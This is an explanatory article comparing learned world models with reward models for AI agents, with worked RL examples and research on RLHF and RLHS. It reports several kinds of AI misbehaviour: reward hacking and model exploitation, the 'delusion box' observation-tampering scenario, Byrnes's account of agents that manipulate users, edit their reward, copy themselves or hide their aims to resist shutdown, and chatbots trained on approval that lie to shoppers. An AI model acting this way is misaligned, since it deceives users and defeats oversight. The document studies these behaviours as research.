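# Learned world models beyond reward modelling, for AI agents that must predict social and physical consequences

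## Reward functions, reward models and world models

In machine learning, a world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, given the present situation and an action an agent might take. A reward model gives a numerical score to what an agent does, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that scores highly. Developers of chatbots and other AI agents have relied heavily on reward models. A growing body of research proposes giving world models a larger role, so that an agent predicts how an action would affect objects and people before the action is scored. Both ideas belong to reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward.

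### A small decision problem

A robot waiter has to carry a tray of glasses from a kitchen to a table. The *state* is the situation at a given moment: the tray is in the kitchen, halfway, delivered or dropped. The robot has two *actions*, walking and hurrying. Walking brings it safely to the halfway point and, on a second step, to the table. Hurrying, which is possible only from the kitchen, delivers the tray in one step with probability 0.8 and drops it with probability 0.2. These probabilities make up the *transition function*, $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A *reward function* assigns 10 to a delivery, −20 to a dropped tray and 0 to everything else. The robot's *policy* is its rule for picking an action in each state.

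Reward that arrives later usually counts for less, and a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while hurrying is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the robot should walk. With $\gamma = 0.3$, walking is worth only 3, so the robot should hurry, even though the floor and the glasses are the same.

The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward to expect from there onward. Under the best policy, values satisfy

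$$V(s) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma V(s') \mid s, a \,\right].$$

With $\gamma$ back at 0.9, the halfway point has a value of 10 and the kitchen a value of 9, even though reaching the halfway point earns nothing. An agent that knows the values can therefore choose well by looking one step ahead. Lambert (2025) warns in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "value" means an estimate of future reward in RL but a moral principle in discussions of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), and that papers do not always separate the two.

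So far the robot has seen everything that matters, but now suppose the floor is wet on 25% of days and the robot cannot tell directly. If it hurries, it drops the tray 50% of the time on a wet floor and 10% of the time on a dry one, which averages to the 0.2 above. Its camera detects a shine on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry days. When the camera detects a shine, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a wet floor from 25% to 57%. The chance of dropping the tray by hurrying then rises from 20% to 33%, and the value of hurrying falls from 4 to about 0.1.

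This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent receives *observations* instead of states, and has to act on its history of observations and actions. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) describes a loop in which the agent uses the transition function to predict the new state, then corrects that prediction with the newest observation. The resulting probabilities over states are the agent's *belief state*. The robot can't see what a diner wants or believes about the delay, just as it can't see the wet floor, so tasks that involve people are nearly always partially observable.

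### Learning the reward from comparisons

It was easy to assign −20 to broken glass because the example is a toy. Most useful tasks come without a score, and the person who wants one done may have only an implicit idea of success. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from this problem and proposes a research programme that separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. A user gives feedback, a reward model learns the user's intentions from it, and an RL agent trains against the reward model's output. The reward model and the agent train at the same time.

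The separation has practical advantages. Users do not have to comment on every move the agent makes or know which earlier moves produced a good result. Developers can switch to a stronger agent without starting again, and can investigate whether a failure lies in the objective or in the behaviour. Leike and colleagues state two assumptions behind the programme, that machines can learn user intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. A diner, for example, can tell that the glasses arrived intact without knowing how to steer a robot. They suggest that agents already trained in this way could help people judge outcomes that are too complex to evaluate unaided. A correct reward function would in principle also rule out harmful side effects and resistance to being switched off, but they note that success is not guaranteed.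 They also set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow.

Reward models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models. Its core idea, learning a reward from people's comparisons, is older than the 2018 paper. People see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. To turn picks into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which each response has a hidden strength and choices are a noisy reflection of it. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, then

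$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and answers A and B score 2 and 1. The formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result because, as Lambert notes, only differences matter. A gap of 3 would give 95%. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.31. If they chose B, it is 1.31, and training makes a larger correction to the model, raising B's score and lowering A's. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for the whole response.

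The next stage trains the policy, which here is the language model that writes the answers. It generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an RL algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that training began with:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x, y) \,\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\right).$$

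Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Lambert points out that the standard set-up lacks much of ordinary RL, including state transitions and discounting. The policy receives a prompt, its entire response counts as one action, and the episode ends when that response is scored. The procedure doesn't represent what the user then does with the carpet, and much of the case against relying on reward models is based on this omission.

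A learned score is also only a proxy. If training optimises it hard enough, the policy tends to find outputs that score well but nobody wanted, which is known as *reward hacking*. Hand-written objectives have the same weakness. Leike and colleagues mention agents that exploited bugs in their simulators, and standard measures of translation quality that yield degenerate results when a system optimises them directly. The KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit the reward model, but does not fix the model itself.

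Some tasks can be scored without a learned model. A program checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one, or whether code passes its tests, and the result sets the reward. Lambert describes the use of these *verifiable rewards* in training Tülu 3, an open family of language models, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. This removes the risk of exploiting a learned model's errors, although code can still pass a weak set of tests without doing its job. A more serious limitation is that verifiable rewards only cover outcomes a program can check, which excludes, for example, whether a letter of condolence will comfort its reader.

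### Predicting instead of scoring

A world model is a learned approximation of the transition function. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) defines it as a mapping from a state and an action to a probability distribution over next states. For the robot waiter, it would be the table of probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, estimated from experience with trays. The table would not include rewards.

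Because the world model contains no rewards, it can be reused when the rewards change. Suppose the diner has a train to catch, so that a tray arriving on the second step earns 3 instead of 10. Walking is now worth 2.7 and hurrying is still worth 4, so the robot should hurry. The floor behaves as before, so a robot with a world model can keep it, swap the reward function and recompute. A robot that has learned only a policy for the old rewards must train again. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, treats this reuse across tasks as a central reason for learning the dynamics separately from the goal.

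When the state is partly hidden, the model predicts the next observation from the history and the proposed action, $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$. Zhu contrasts this with passive prediction, $p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t})$, which can learn from ordinary video because it needs no record of actions, but which averages over whatever the people in the video happened to do. To choose an action, an agent needs an *interventional prediction*, a forecast of what would follow if it took that action. Even when actions are recorded, the frequency of an outcome in the recordings can differ from this forecast. For example, if human waiters hurry only when they can see that the floor is dry, they might drop one hurried tray in ten, while a robot that hurried in all conditions might drop one in five.

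An agent can act from a trained policy or by *planning*. A trained policy maps a situation directly to an action, and whatever it learned about consequences is fixed in its parameters. This is fast and can work very well in familiar conditions. An agent that plans takes several candidate actions or sequences of actions, applies the world model repeatedly to predict a future for each (a *rollout*), scores those futures and picks the best. It commonly carries out only the first action of the chosen sequence, observes what happened and plans again, which keeps small prediction errors from accumulating. Planning requires computation at every step. A compromise is to train a policy inside the world model and then let it act without search, though Zhu cautions that the result depends on how accurate the model is, particularly in situations unlike its training data.

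### The history of the term

The idea of a world model is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) suggested that thinking relies on a "small-scale model" in the brain, which represents a person's or animal's surroundings and possible actions and lets it test options without trying each one in reality. Craik, a psychologist, drew examples from engineering. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like a tide but combines oscillations in the way a tide does. Shipbuilders tested the design of the Queen Mary on a model in a tank because that was cheaper than building full-size ships. A model in this sense must share the structure of the process it imitates in the respects that matter at the time, but it need not look like that process.

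Early AI researchers built such models by hand. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s that answered questions about a miniature world of blocks. It reports that the approach failed to scale to realistic settings, and that the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given it up by the late 1980s because, in his view, "the world is its own best model".

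Learned models offered a way to avoid the hand-coding. Around 1990, Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* described Dyna, a family of programs that learn a world model while they act and use it to generate extra, hypothetical experience. In a maze on a six-by-nine grid, Sutton compared a program that learned only from real steps with versions that added 10 or 100 imagined steps after each real one. Halfway through its second trip, the program without imagined steps had learned only the last move before the goal. The version with 100 imagined steps was generally following the shortest path by its fourth trip. When Sutton blocked the short path after the programs had learned it, one version of Dyna nearly stopped reaching the goal, while two others found the detour after about 800 steps. This was an early sign that an outdated model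 can severely harm an agent's performance.

Jürgen Schmidhuber was working on similar combinations of a controller and a predictive network in the same year. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) made the term "world model" popular, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats it as a revival of that earlier work. Ha and Schmidhuber trained one network to compress each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers (a *latent state*) and another to predict the next list from the current one, the action and a running memory. A tiny controller with 867 parameters chose the actions. On a car-racing game it averaged 906 points, where 900 counts as solving the task. Without access to the predictor's memory, it averaged 632.

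For a second game, in which the player dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely in the predictor's imagined version and then moved it to the real one. After some tuning of how random the imagined game was, the controller survived for about 1,100 time steps in the real game, against the 750 required. With the randomness turned nearly off, the imagined monsters never fired. The controller then scored 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 in the imagined game but only 193 in the real one, slightly worse than acting at random. This is called *model exploitation*, because the controller had learned behaviour that scored well only where the model was wrong.

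The term "world model" has since spread well beyond RL. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic World Modeling* that computer-vision researchers often use it for generators of video or 3D scenes, and that researchers on language agents use it for text simulations of websites or groups of people. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) counts at least six kinds of research object called world models, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus even on what a world model should predict.

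Some of this drift is harmless, but a video generator that takes no action as input cannot be used directly to compare actions, even if its footage is photorealistic. *World Models* (2026), a survey that shares its title with the 2018 paper, would call such systems generative world simulators and keep "predictive world model" for models that forecast states conditioned on actions and support decisions. Chu and colleagues likewise judge a world model by the decisions it makes possible. They add that the constraints on a good forecast vary with the domain: forecasts about a robot arm must be consistent with physical interaction, and forecasts about a conversation must be consistent with the beliefs, goals and norms of the people in it.

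## The argument for predicting consequences instead of scoring behaviour

The case for moving from reward models to world models has four premises:

1. Much of what people care about in an action is its consequences.
2. Anyone who scores an action before its consequences arrive has to predict them.
3. A single score hides that prediction, so people cannot find or correct the errors in it.
4. People can check an explicit model of consequences, and can reuse it when their goals change.

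If the premises hold, developers should train a model to predict an action's consequences and then score those predicted consequences, instead of training a model to score the action directly. The premises come from different literatures, and all are open to objection.

### A walking frame in a doorway

A household robot tidying up at night finds a walking frame in a bedroom doorway. The person who uses it is asleep and has a 30% chance of getting up before morning. A clear doorway scores 1, waking the person scores −0.5 and a fall scores −100. The robot can leave the frame, move it silently, or move it and wake the person to say where it is.

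If the robot leaves the frame, a person who gets up has a 1% chance of falling, so the expected loss from a fall is 0.3 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.3. If the robot moves the frame silently, the person still believes it is in the doorway. If they get up, they reach for the old place with probability 0.8, and someone who reaches for a frame that isn't there falls with probability 0.1. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 2.4, which far outweighs the benefit of a clear doorway. Telling the person lowers the chance of reaching for the old place to 0.05 and the expected loss to 0.15.

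| Action | Chance of a fall | Value, if the model includes the person's beliefs | Value, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the frame | 0.3% | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Move it silently | 2.4% | −1.4 | 1 |
| Move it, wake the person and tell them | 0.15% | 0.35 | 0.5 |

The last column comes from a model that tracks the frame, the doorway and the person's body but not what the person believes. In that model, someone who gets up walks to wherever the frame now stands, so moving it carries no risk. The robot therefore picks the silent move, although it is the worst of the three. A reward model that scored rooms for tidiness would lead it to the same choice.

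The decision depends heavily on the figure of 0.8. If $p$ is the chance that an uninformed person reaches for the old place, the silent move is worth $1 - 3p$ and becomes the best option when $p$ is below about 0.22. That might be true of someone who always switches on a lamp and looks around first. A carer who knows the person could correct this one number, but could do little with only a score of 1. The figures are invented, so the example shows how leaving out a belief can reverse a choice but doesn't show how often it would.

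*AI and World Models* (2026) makes a similar point about Yoshua Bengio's proposal to use a probabilistic world model to estimate the risks of an AI system's proposed actions. To veto harmful actions effectively, the model would have to forecast the social world as well as the physical one. A model that blocked any action with more than a 1% chance of causing a fall would stop the silent move only if it represented the person's mistaken belief. *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics* (2025) argues more generally for combining social and physical forecasts.

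### An early version of the proposal

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) explicitly proposed predicting first and evaluating afterwards, well before the current interest in world models. An agent would infer a model of its environment from experience, then compute utility, which here takes the place of reward, from the state of that model. Designers already defined utility this way for agents with hand-built models, but Hibbard described the proposal as new for agents that have to learn their models.

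Hibbard worried about agents that tamper with their own observations. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others, including a perfect reward. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, honest behaviour earns 0.8 on average, and the box always gives 1. If the agent thinks the box exists with probability $p$, using it is worth at least $p$, while ignoring it is worth at most $0.8p + (1 - p)$. Using the box is better once $p$ passes about 0.83, and exploration can bring $p$ as close to 1 as the agent needs.

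People mostly avoid this trap, and Hibbard offered a domestic explanation. Hibbard's dogs were out of sight, but a mental model placed them in the kitchen, probably resting, and Hibbard judged their happiness from the model. In the mathematical version, an agent with history $h$ considers each possible hidden course of events $z$ and averages:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h)\, u(h, z).$$

If the history makes it 90% likely that the dogs are content (worth 1) and 10% likely that they are not (worth 0), the utility is 0.9. Playing a film of happy dogs does not raise the utility, because a good model represents the film as a film and not as evidence about the kitchen.

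Hibbard supported the proposal with two small examples and did not prove that it works for any broad class of agents. The proposal also requires the designer to describe "dogs" or "happiness" before the agent has learned its model, and the description may match nothing that the agent learns. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) develops the approach with an agent that earns utility when its action matches a variable it can't observe and has to infer. The designer still has to assume that the description will pick out the right variable.

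### Duties as well as outcomes

Christiano (2023), one of the developers of RLHF, writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that in the simplest plausible strategies for alignment, people evaluate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences. On this account, RLHF was always partly about consequences, and Christiano says one reason simple versions might fail is that consequences are difficult to evaluate.

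People care about more than consequences. A robot that moves someone's walking frame without asking has arguably overstepped, even if the owner sleeps until morning and does not need it. A lie can be wrong even if nobody acts on it. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) mentions a related view among some behavioural economists, who doubt that preferences exist as such. On that view, talk of preferences may indirectly capture other things, including perceived norms, ethical duties and legal constraints.

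A system that predicts outcomes can also account for duties. An evaluator can score the whole course of events, including whether the owner agreed, or a rule can exclude some actions before planning starts. Many duties also depend on predictions. For example, whether a remark deceives someone depends on what they will believe after hearing it. But predictions cannot establish that consent matters, and a person who looks directly at the action may spot rudeness or presumption more easily than a world model would. Scoring behaviour directly remains reasonable for this part of ethics. The premise is only that *much* of what people care about is consequences, which supports adding a world model to direct judgement more than replacing direct judgement with a world model.

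### The prediction inside a human judgement

Consequences are usually uncertain, so evaluating an action in advance requires estimating probabilities as well as deciding what is good. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick trace this idea to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to weigh the probability of a good or evil along with the good or evil itself. Similarly, a person comparing two chatbot answers about a headache can't see whether the headache goes away, so they have to estimate which advice would help.

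Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call this "human prejudgement". They point out that RLHF uses human experts' judgements in place of the learned estimates of future reward used in earlier RL systems. In their view this also limits performance, because an agent cannot discover a strategy whose value its raters don't recognise. An expert who reads a new cake recipe and dislikes it will give it a low score, even if people who ate the cake would have enjoyed it.

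Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) list many ways in which evaluators' judgements go wrong in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a problem tractable if developers could address it within RLHF and fundamental if overcoming it would take a different method.

Some of the problems come from the limits of human evaluators. People make mistakes when they are tired, hurried or bored, and payment per example encourages them to cut corners. They may also see too little of the situation. In one experiment, people judged a robotic hand from two-dimensional images, and the hand learned to block their view of an object instead of moving towards it. Casper and colleagues classify both problems as tractable, but they consider it fundamental that people judge difficult work poorly even with full information and plenty of time. Evaluators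 of machine-written summaries, for example, missed more than half of the critical errors although they had no time limit. Casper and colleagues also consider it fundamental that confident or flattering answers can mislead evaluators, because training then rewards a model for misleading them.

Developers also struggle to recruit a representative group of evaluators. OpenAI reported that about half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were aged 25 to 34. Some evaluators hold harmful opinions, and a malicious one can poison the data. Casper and colleagues think developers can address these problems within RLHF, but not the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback, or the limits of each form of feedback. For example, comparisons do not record how strongly someone prefers an answer. Suppose evaluators always value answer A at 1, but value answer B at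 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, because they overlook its merits. They will prefer A 60% of the time, even though B's average value is 4.

A world model could plausibly help evaluators with what they can't see or work out, by showing them results they would otherwise have to imagine. *RLHS* (2025) tests this idea with simulated outcomes. But a better forecast would not make a group of evaluators more representative or settle disagreements about values. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of only 63% to 77% among evaluators, or between evaluators and researchers.

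Some judgements also require little or no prediction. Someone checking a proof or the grammar of a sentence needs only the proof or sentence itself. An evaluator who can wait for the result can measure it instead of predicting it, as Silver and Sutton prefer. The claim that scoring requires prediction therefore applies to actions whose important effects have not happened yet.

### What a single number leaves out

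Many RL programs learn a *Q-value* for each action in each state, which is the total reward expected after taking that action. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved that the expected future cannot, in general, be recovered from these values. In their counterexample, a player makes two moves, each up or down, and earns 2 if the moves match or 1 if they differ. The best total from the start is 2 whether the program's route is up-up or down-down, so that value does not reveal the route.

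The −0.3 score for leaving the walking frame alone is ambiguous in the same way. A carer would want to know whether it represents a 0.3% chance of a fall or a 60% chance that something wakes the person.

Yau and colleagues' remedy is to have the program learn a second quantity alongside its Q-values, which they call a belief map. For each state and action, the map $H$ records how often the program expects to be in every later state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. If $R$ holds the rewards, then

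$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)[s',a']\; R(s',a').$$

The map divides each score into the expected events that produced it. Yau and colleagues tried this on blackjack with one well-trained program and one that had learned from a small, fixed set of past experience. The second program's belief map showed that it stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated the chance that another card would take it over 21. The equation is exact only when the program stores its values in a table and starts them at zero, but an approximate version for neural networks was informative in their experiments.

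Predicted consequences are worth seeing because the values assigned to a robot's options may be wrong. With a perfect value function, the robot would need only the values −0.3, −1.4 and 0.35 to choose between its options, and information about falls and doorways would add nothing. Developers usually test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to judge the results. Casper and colleagues point out that human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so evaluators are likely to miss the same errors in the test that they missed in training.

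The belief map does weaken the argument in another respect, because it makes the prediction visible without a full world model. Developers could keep their scores and attach a record of expected outcomes. But the record only describes what will happen if the program keeps following its current policy, so developers can't use it to predict the consequences of a policy the program has never followed.

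Even an explicit prediction can leave out too much if it describes only one future. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts several possible responses to each action an agent might take in a negotiation or other social task, with a probability and an outcome value for each response. Across five environments, two of which were absent from training, the model had the best average performance on 13 of 15 measures. Keeping several futures and their probabilities improved outcomes in all five. The agent must still compare its options, but it can consider unlikely, serious possibilities when it does.

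### Reusing and checking a model

Like the robot waiter, the household robot can keep its world model when the rewards change. If the owner has an operation the next day and the penalty for waking them is 2 instead of 0.5, waking and telling them is worth 1 − 2 − 0.15 = −1.15, and the robot should leave the frame where it is. If the robot relied on a reward model that had learned to favour waking the person, developers would have to collect new judgements.

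A model of consequences can also help an agent learn from actions it did not take. Wolfe explains in *Agentic World Models* that most language-model agents receive one reward for an entire attempt at a task. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) studies this situation in environments where an agent earns 1 for completing a task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise, so the value of a state is the probability of eventual success. If one action leads to a state with a 70% chance of success and another to a state with a 40% chance, the first is better by 30 percentage points. The agent sees only the result of the action it takes, but a world model can predict the state the other action would have led to. For this to work, the evaluator has to rank the states correctly, the predicted states have to preserve the real differences between actions, and the resulting training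 has to improve the agent when it acts without the model.

People can already check a world model's predictions against what happens. If a model predicts that the person will reach for where the walking frame used to be, someone can watch whether they do. A score of 1 for moving the frame can't be checked this way, because it doesn't predict an event. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* describes a more ambitious kind of checking, in which researchers could look inside a powerful AI system's world model, add or remove concepts and perhaps run hypothetical scenarios. Most learned models are large neural networks, which are much harder to read than the table of probabilities for the walking frame.

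*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) found that a world model's uncertainty was a poor guide to danger, with a correlation below 0.15 between uncertainty and the actual risk of the task. Uncertainty concerns where things will be, whereas risk depends on how close they are to a limit, so a model can predict with little uncertainty that a robot will pass one centimetre from a wall. Adding a separate model trained on records of real collisions reduced collisions to between 1% and 14%, without any change to the world model or the planner. The added model was a learned score, much like a reward model, but it learned from outcomes rather than from anyone's opinion of the behaviour.

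### The success of agents trained on rewards

By late 2026 the best AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and rewards played a large part in their training. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether a separate world model is worth building. Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues (2021) had already hypothesised in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising reward.

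Software is well suited to learning from rewards because tests supply verifiable rewards and an agent can try again thousands of times. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that the main obstacle elsewhere, as with robots and scientific experiments, is the expense of taking real actions to obtain a reward. Even cheap trials can be undesirable for reasons of privacy or safety. For example, a robot can't be allowed to learn about walking frames by letting people fall. The paper proposes a learned substitute for the real environment. It uses "world model" broadly, to include models of rewards and of the tasks an agent will meet.

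These agents have not learned from rewards alone, either. The language models inside them first learned to predict enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about what people do and what happens next. *General agents need world models* (Richens et al., 2025) also shows theoretically that any agent able to generalise across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. But if capable agents already contain such a model, they may not need a separate one to be capable, and the argument for building one has to rely more on the benefits of inspecting and reusing its predictions.

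### Rewards from measured outcomes

Silver and Sutton accept that judging actions in advance is a poor way to train an agent, but their main remedy is to measure what happens afterwards. A health assistant could earn reward from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. Human reports can also provide reward if they describe an effect, such as whether a cake was tasty. A neural network would choose and combine the signals that suit the user's goal, and the user's satisfaction would adjust the combination over time. They describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback at the top and measured signals below.

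In this plan, the assistant would use a world model to predict how a gym or a health podcast might affect the user's heart rate, sleep and later conversation before recommending it, and would keep correcting the model as results came in. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and may be harder to interpret. They think people could correct a bad reward function by trial and error as signs of concern appeared, though they offer "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

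Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI may well take this form but rejects the plan for controlling it. He first describes how an agent could game the measurements. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward includes the user's approval, the agent could pressure or manipulate the user into approving. Byrnes argues that adjusting the mixture of reward signals does not help if every available mixture would lead a sufficiently capable agent to behave dangerously.

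Measurement also comes too late for some decisions. An agent that plans must judge its plans before carrying them out, so it relies on a learned value function. In unfamiliar situations, this can differ from the reward function. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding. An AI agent might similarly prefer a plan that its reward function would have penalised. If the agent plans to edit its reward function or copy itself elsewhere, a penalty afterwards would be too late to stop it.

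The two sides differ most over whether people will still be able to correct agents. Byrnes accepts that developers can now switch off a misbehaving agent, change the reward and try again, but worries that a good enough planner would foresee this and hide its aims or make itself hard to switch off. Neither side has an experiment that settles the question. Developers have seen many agents game their rewards, but Byrnes's conclusion about future agents is an extrapolation, and so is Silver and Sutton's hope that gradual correction will keep working. Byrnes considers limiting agents to short-term rewards, which might reduce the danger, but notes that this would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

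More accurate predictions about people would not resolve the dispute. Byrnes imagines watching Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer can learn what Ahmed wants and what queueing leads to without coming to care whether he gets the ice cream. Similarly, a world model can predict that a sleeping person will reach for a missing walking frame and fall, but the penalty of 100 has to come from the reward function.

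## Training on simulated consequences instead of immediate approval

If evaluators misjudge an action because they have to guess its results, developers can show them the results before asking for a rating. Because waiting for real results can be slow or dangerous, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) uses a world model to generate plausible ones. *RLHS*, which appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, tests the method on chatbots that help people choose what to buy.

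### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three for sale has it. The shop's chatbot can read the specifications, but the shopper sees only the prices. The paper scores buying nothing as 0 and buying an item that fails the requirement as −1. Buying a suitable item scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable item scores 1.

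If the chatbot is honest, the shopper leaves with nothing and scores 0. If it claims that the cheapest television has 8K, the shopper might be 95% sure this is true and expect the purchase to be worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.9. The purchase is actually worth −1, but the shopper rates the chatbot before finding out.

The 0.9 is a *foresight value*, which is how good an outcome looks at the moment of judging. *RLHS* defines it as

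$$\overrightarrow{V}(z^H) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H(\cdot \mid z^H)}\left[\, EU(s, z^H) \,\right].$$

Here $z^H$ is the person's state of mind after the conversation, and $b^H$ is what they then believe about the world. $EU(s, z^H)$ is the utility they can expect if the world is really in state $s$ and they act on that state of mind. The *hindsight value* replaces the person's beliefs with the world model's estimate $P^W$, which depends on the model's own internal state $z^W$:

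$$\overleftarrow{V}(z^H) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\left[\, EU(s, z^H) \,\right].$$

The person's state of mind still appears inside the brackets because the conversation affects which television they buy, but it no longer affects which features that television turns out to have. If the world model correctly gives the television no chance of having 8K, the hindsight value of the purchase is −1. Training on hindsight values would therefore favour honesty, whereas training on foresight values would favour the false claim, which has a value of 0.9 compared with 0 for honesty.

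### The training loop

In the shopping experiments, training goes through six steps:

1. The training program draws a scenario, with three products, their prices and features, and a requirement for the shopper.
2. The chatbot talks to a simulated shopper, played by another language model.
3. The simulated shopper reasons about the conversation and buys one of the products or none.
4. The world model generates the outcome of that choice, such as the discovery that the television lacks 8K.
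5. An evaluator, which can be a person or a language model, compares two of these episodes and picks the better service.
6. A training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

The ordinary RLHF in these experiments leaves out step 4. RLHS has two versions. With partial hindsight, the evaluator learns only about the product the shopper bought. With oracle hindsight, the evaluator learns everything relevant, including facts about the products the shopper turned down.

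For the last step, the paper uses two common algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) follows the usual RLHF procedure, with a separate reward model, which RLHS trains on better-informed judgements. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the chatbot directly from the evaluator's choices. Neither version uses a world model in place of a reward model. After training, the chatbot answers without running any simulation.

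### Results with simulated and real shoppers

The experiments cover shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each task has ten categories, and each option has a price and eight features. The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and training used 10,000 comparisons per task. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the world model and the evaluator, so no human judgements went into the training. As a check, 30 people judged each of ten training scenarios. In all ten, the majority preferred the same shop as the larger model.

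When Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate approval with PPO, its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the shoppers' true utility fell to −0.71. With partial hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. With DPO, true utility was −0.51 for immediate approval and 0.18 for partial hindsight.

The team then recruited 200 people online. Each took part in one of ten shopping scenarios with a chatbot, a version of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on either immediate approval or partial hindsight. They received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

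| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

In the first row, people who were about to regret a purchase gave almost the same rating as people who were about to be satisfied. A developer who collected only immediate ratings, as in ordinary RLHF, would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

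This is good evidence about a narrow kind of advice. The participants spent about five minutes on the task, bought nothing with their own money and learned the consequences from a line on a screen. Whether each purchase was suitable depended on one hidden fact, so developers could probably get much of the benefit by giving evaluators the specification sheet. Simulation would be more useful for predicting outcomes nobody has written down, such as the effect of a career change or a difficult conversation, but the study doesn't test such cases.

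There is some evidence that the training carried over to other tasks. Training Llama-3-8B only on the shopping task with RLHS raised its average accuracy on a set of hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate approval.

In *Machine Bullshit*, many of the same researchers later measured how often these chatbots claimed that the cheapest product had the feature a shopper wanted, before and after training on immediate approval (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). These claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the chatbot had information that the feature was absent, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the specifications didn't mention it. The researchers also used the probabilities the chatbots gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate what they internally treated as true. They concluded that training had mainly weakened the connection between these estimates and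 the chatbots' claims, and had changed the estimates less. This supports the premise of RLHS that training on immediate approval encourages misleading answers, but it does not test RLHS itself, for which the evidence still comes mainly from the team that proposed it.

### When an inaccurate simulator is good enough

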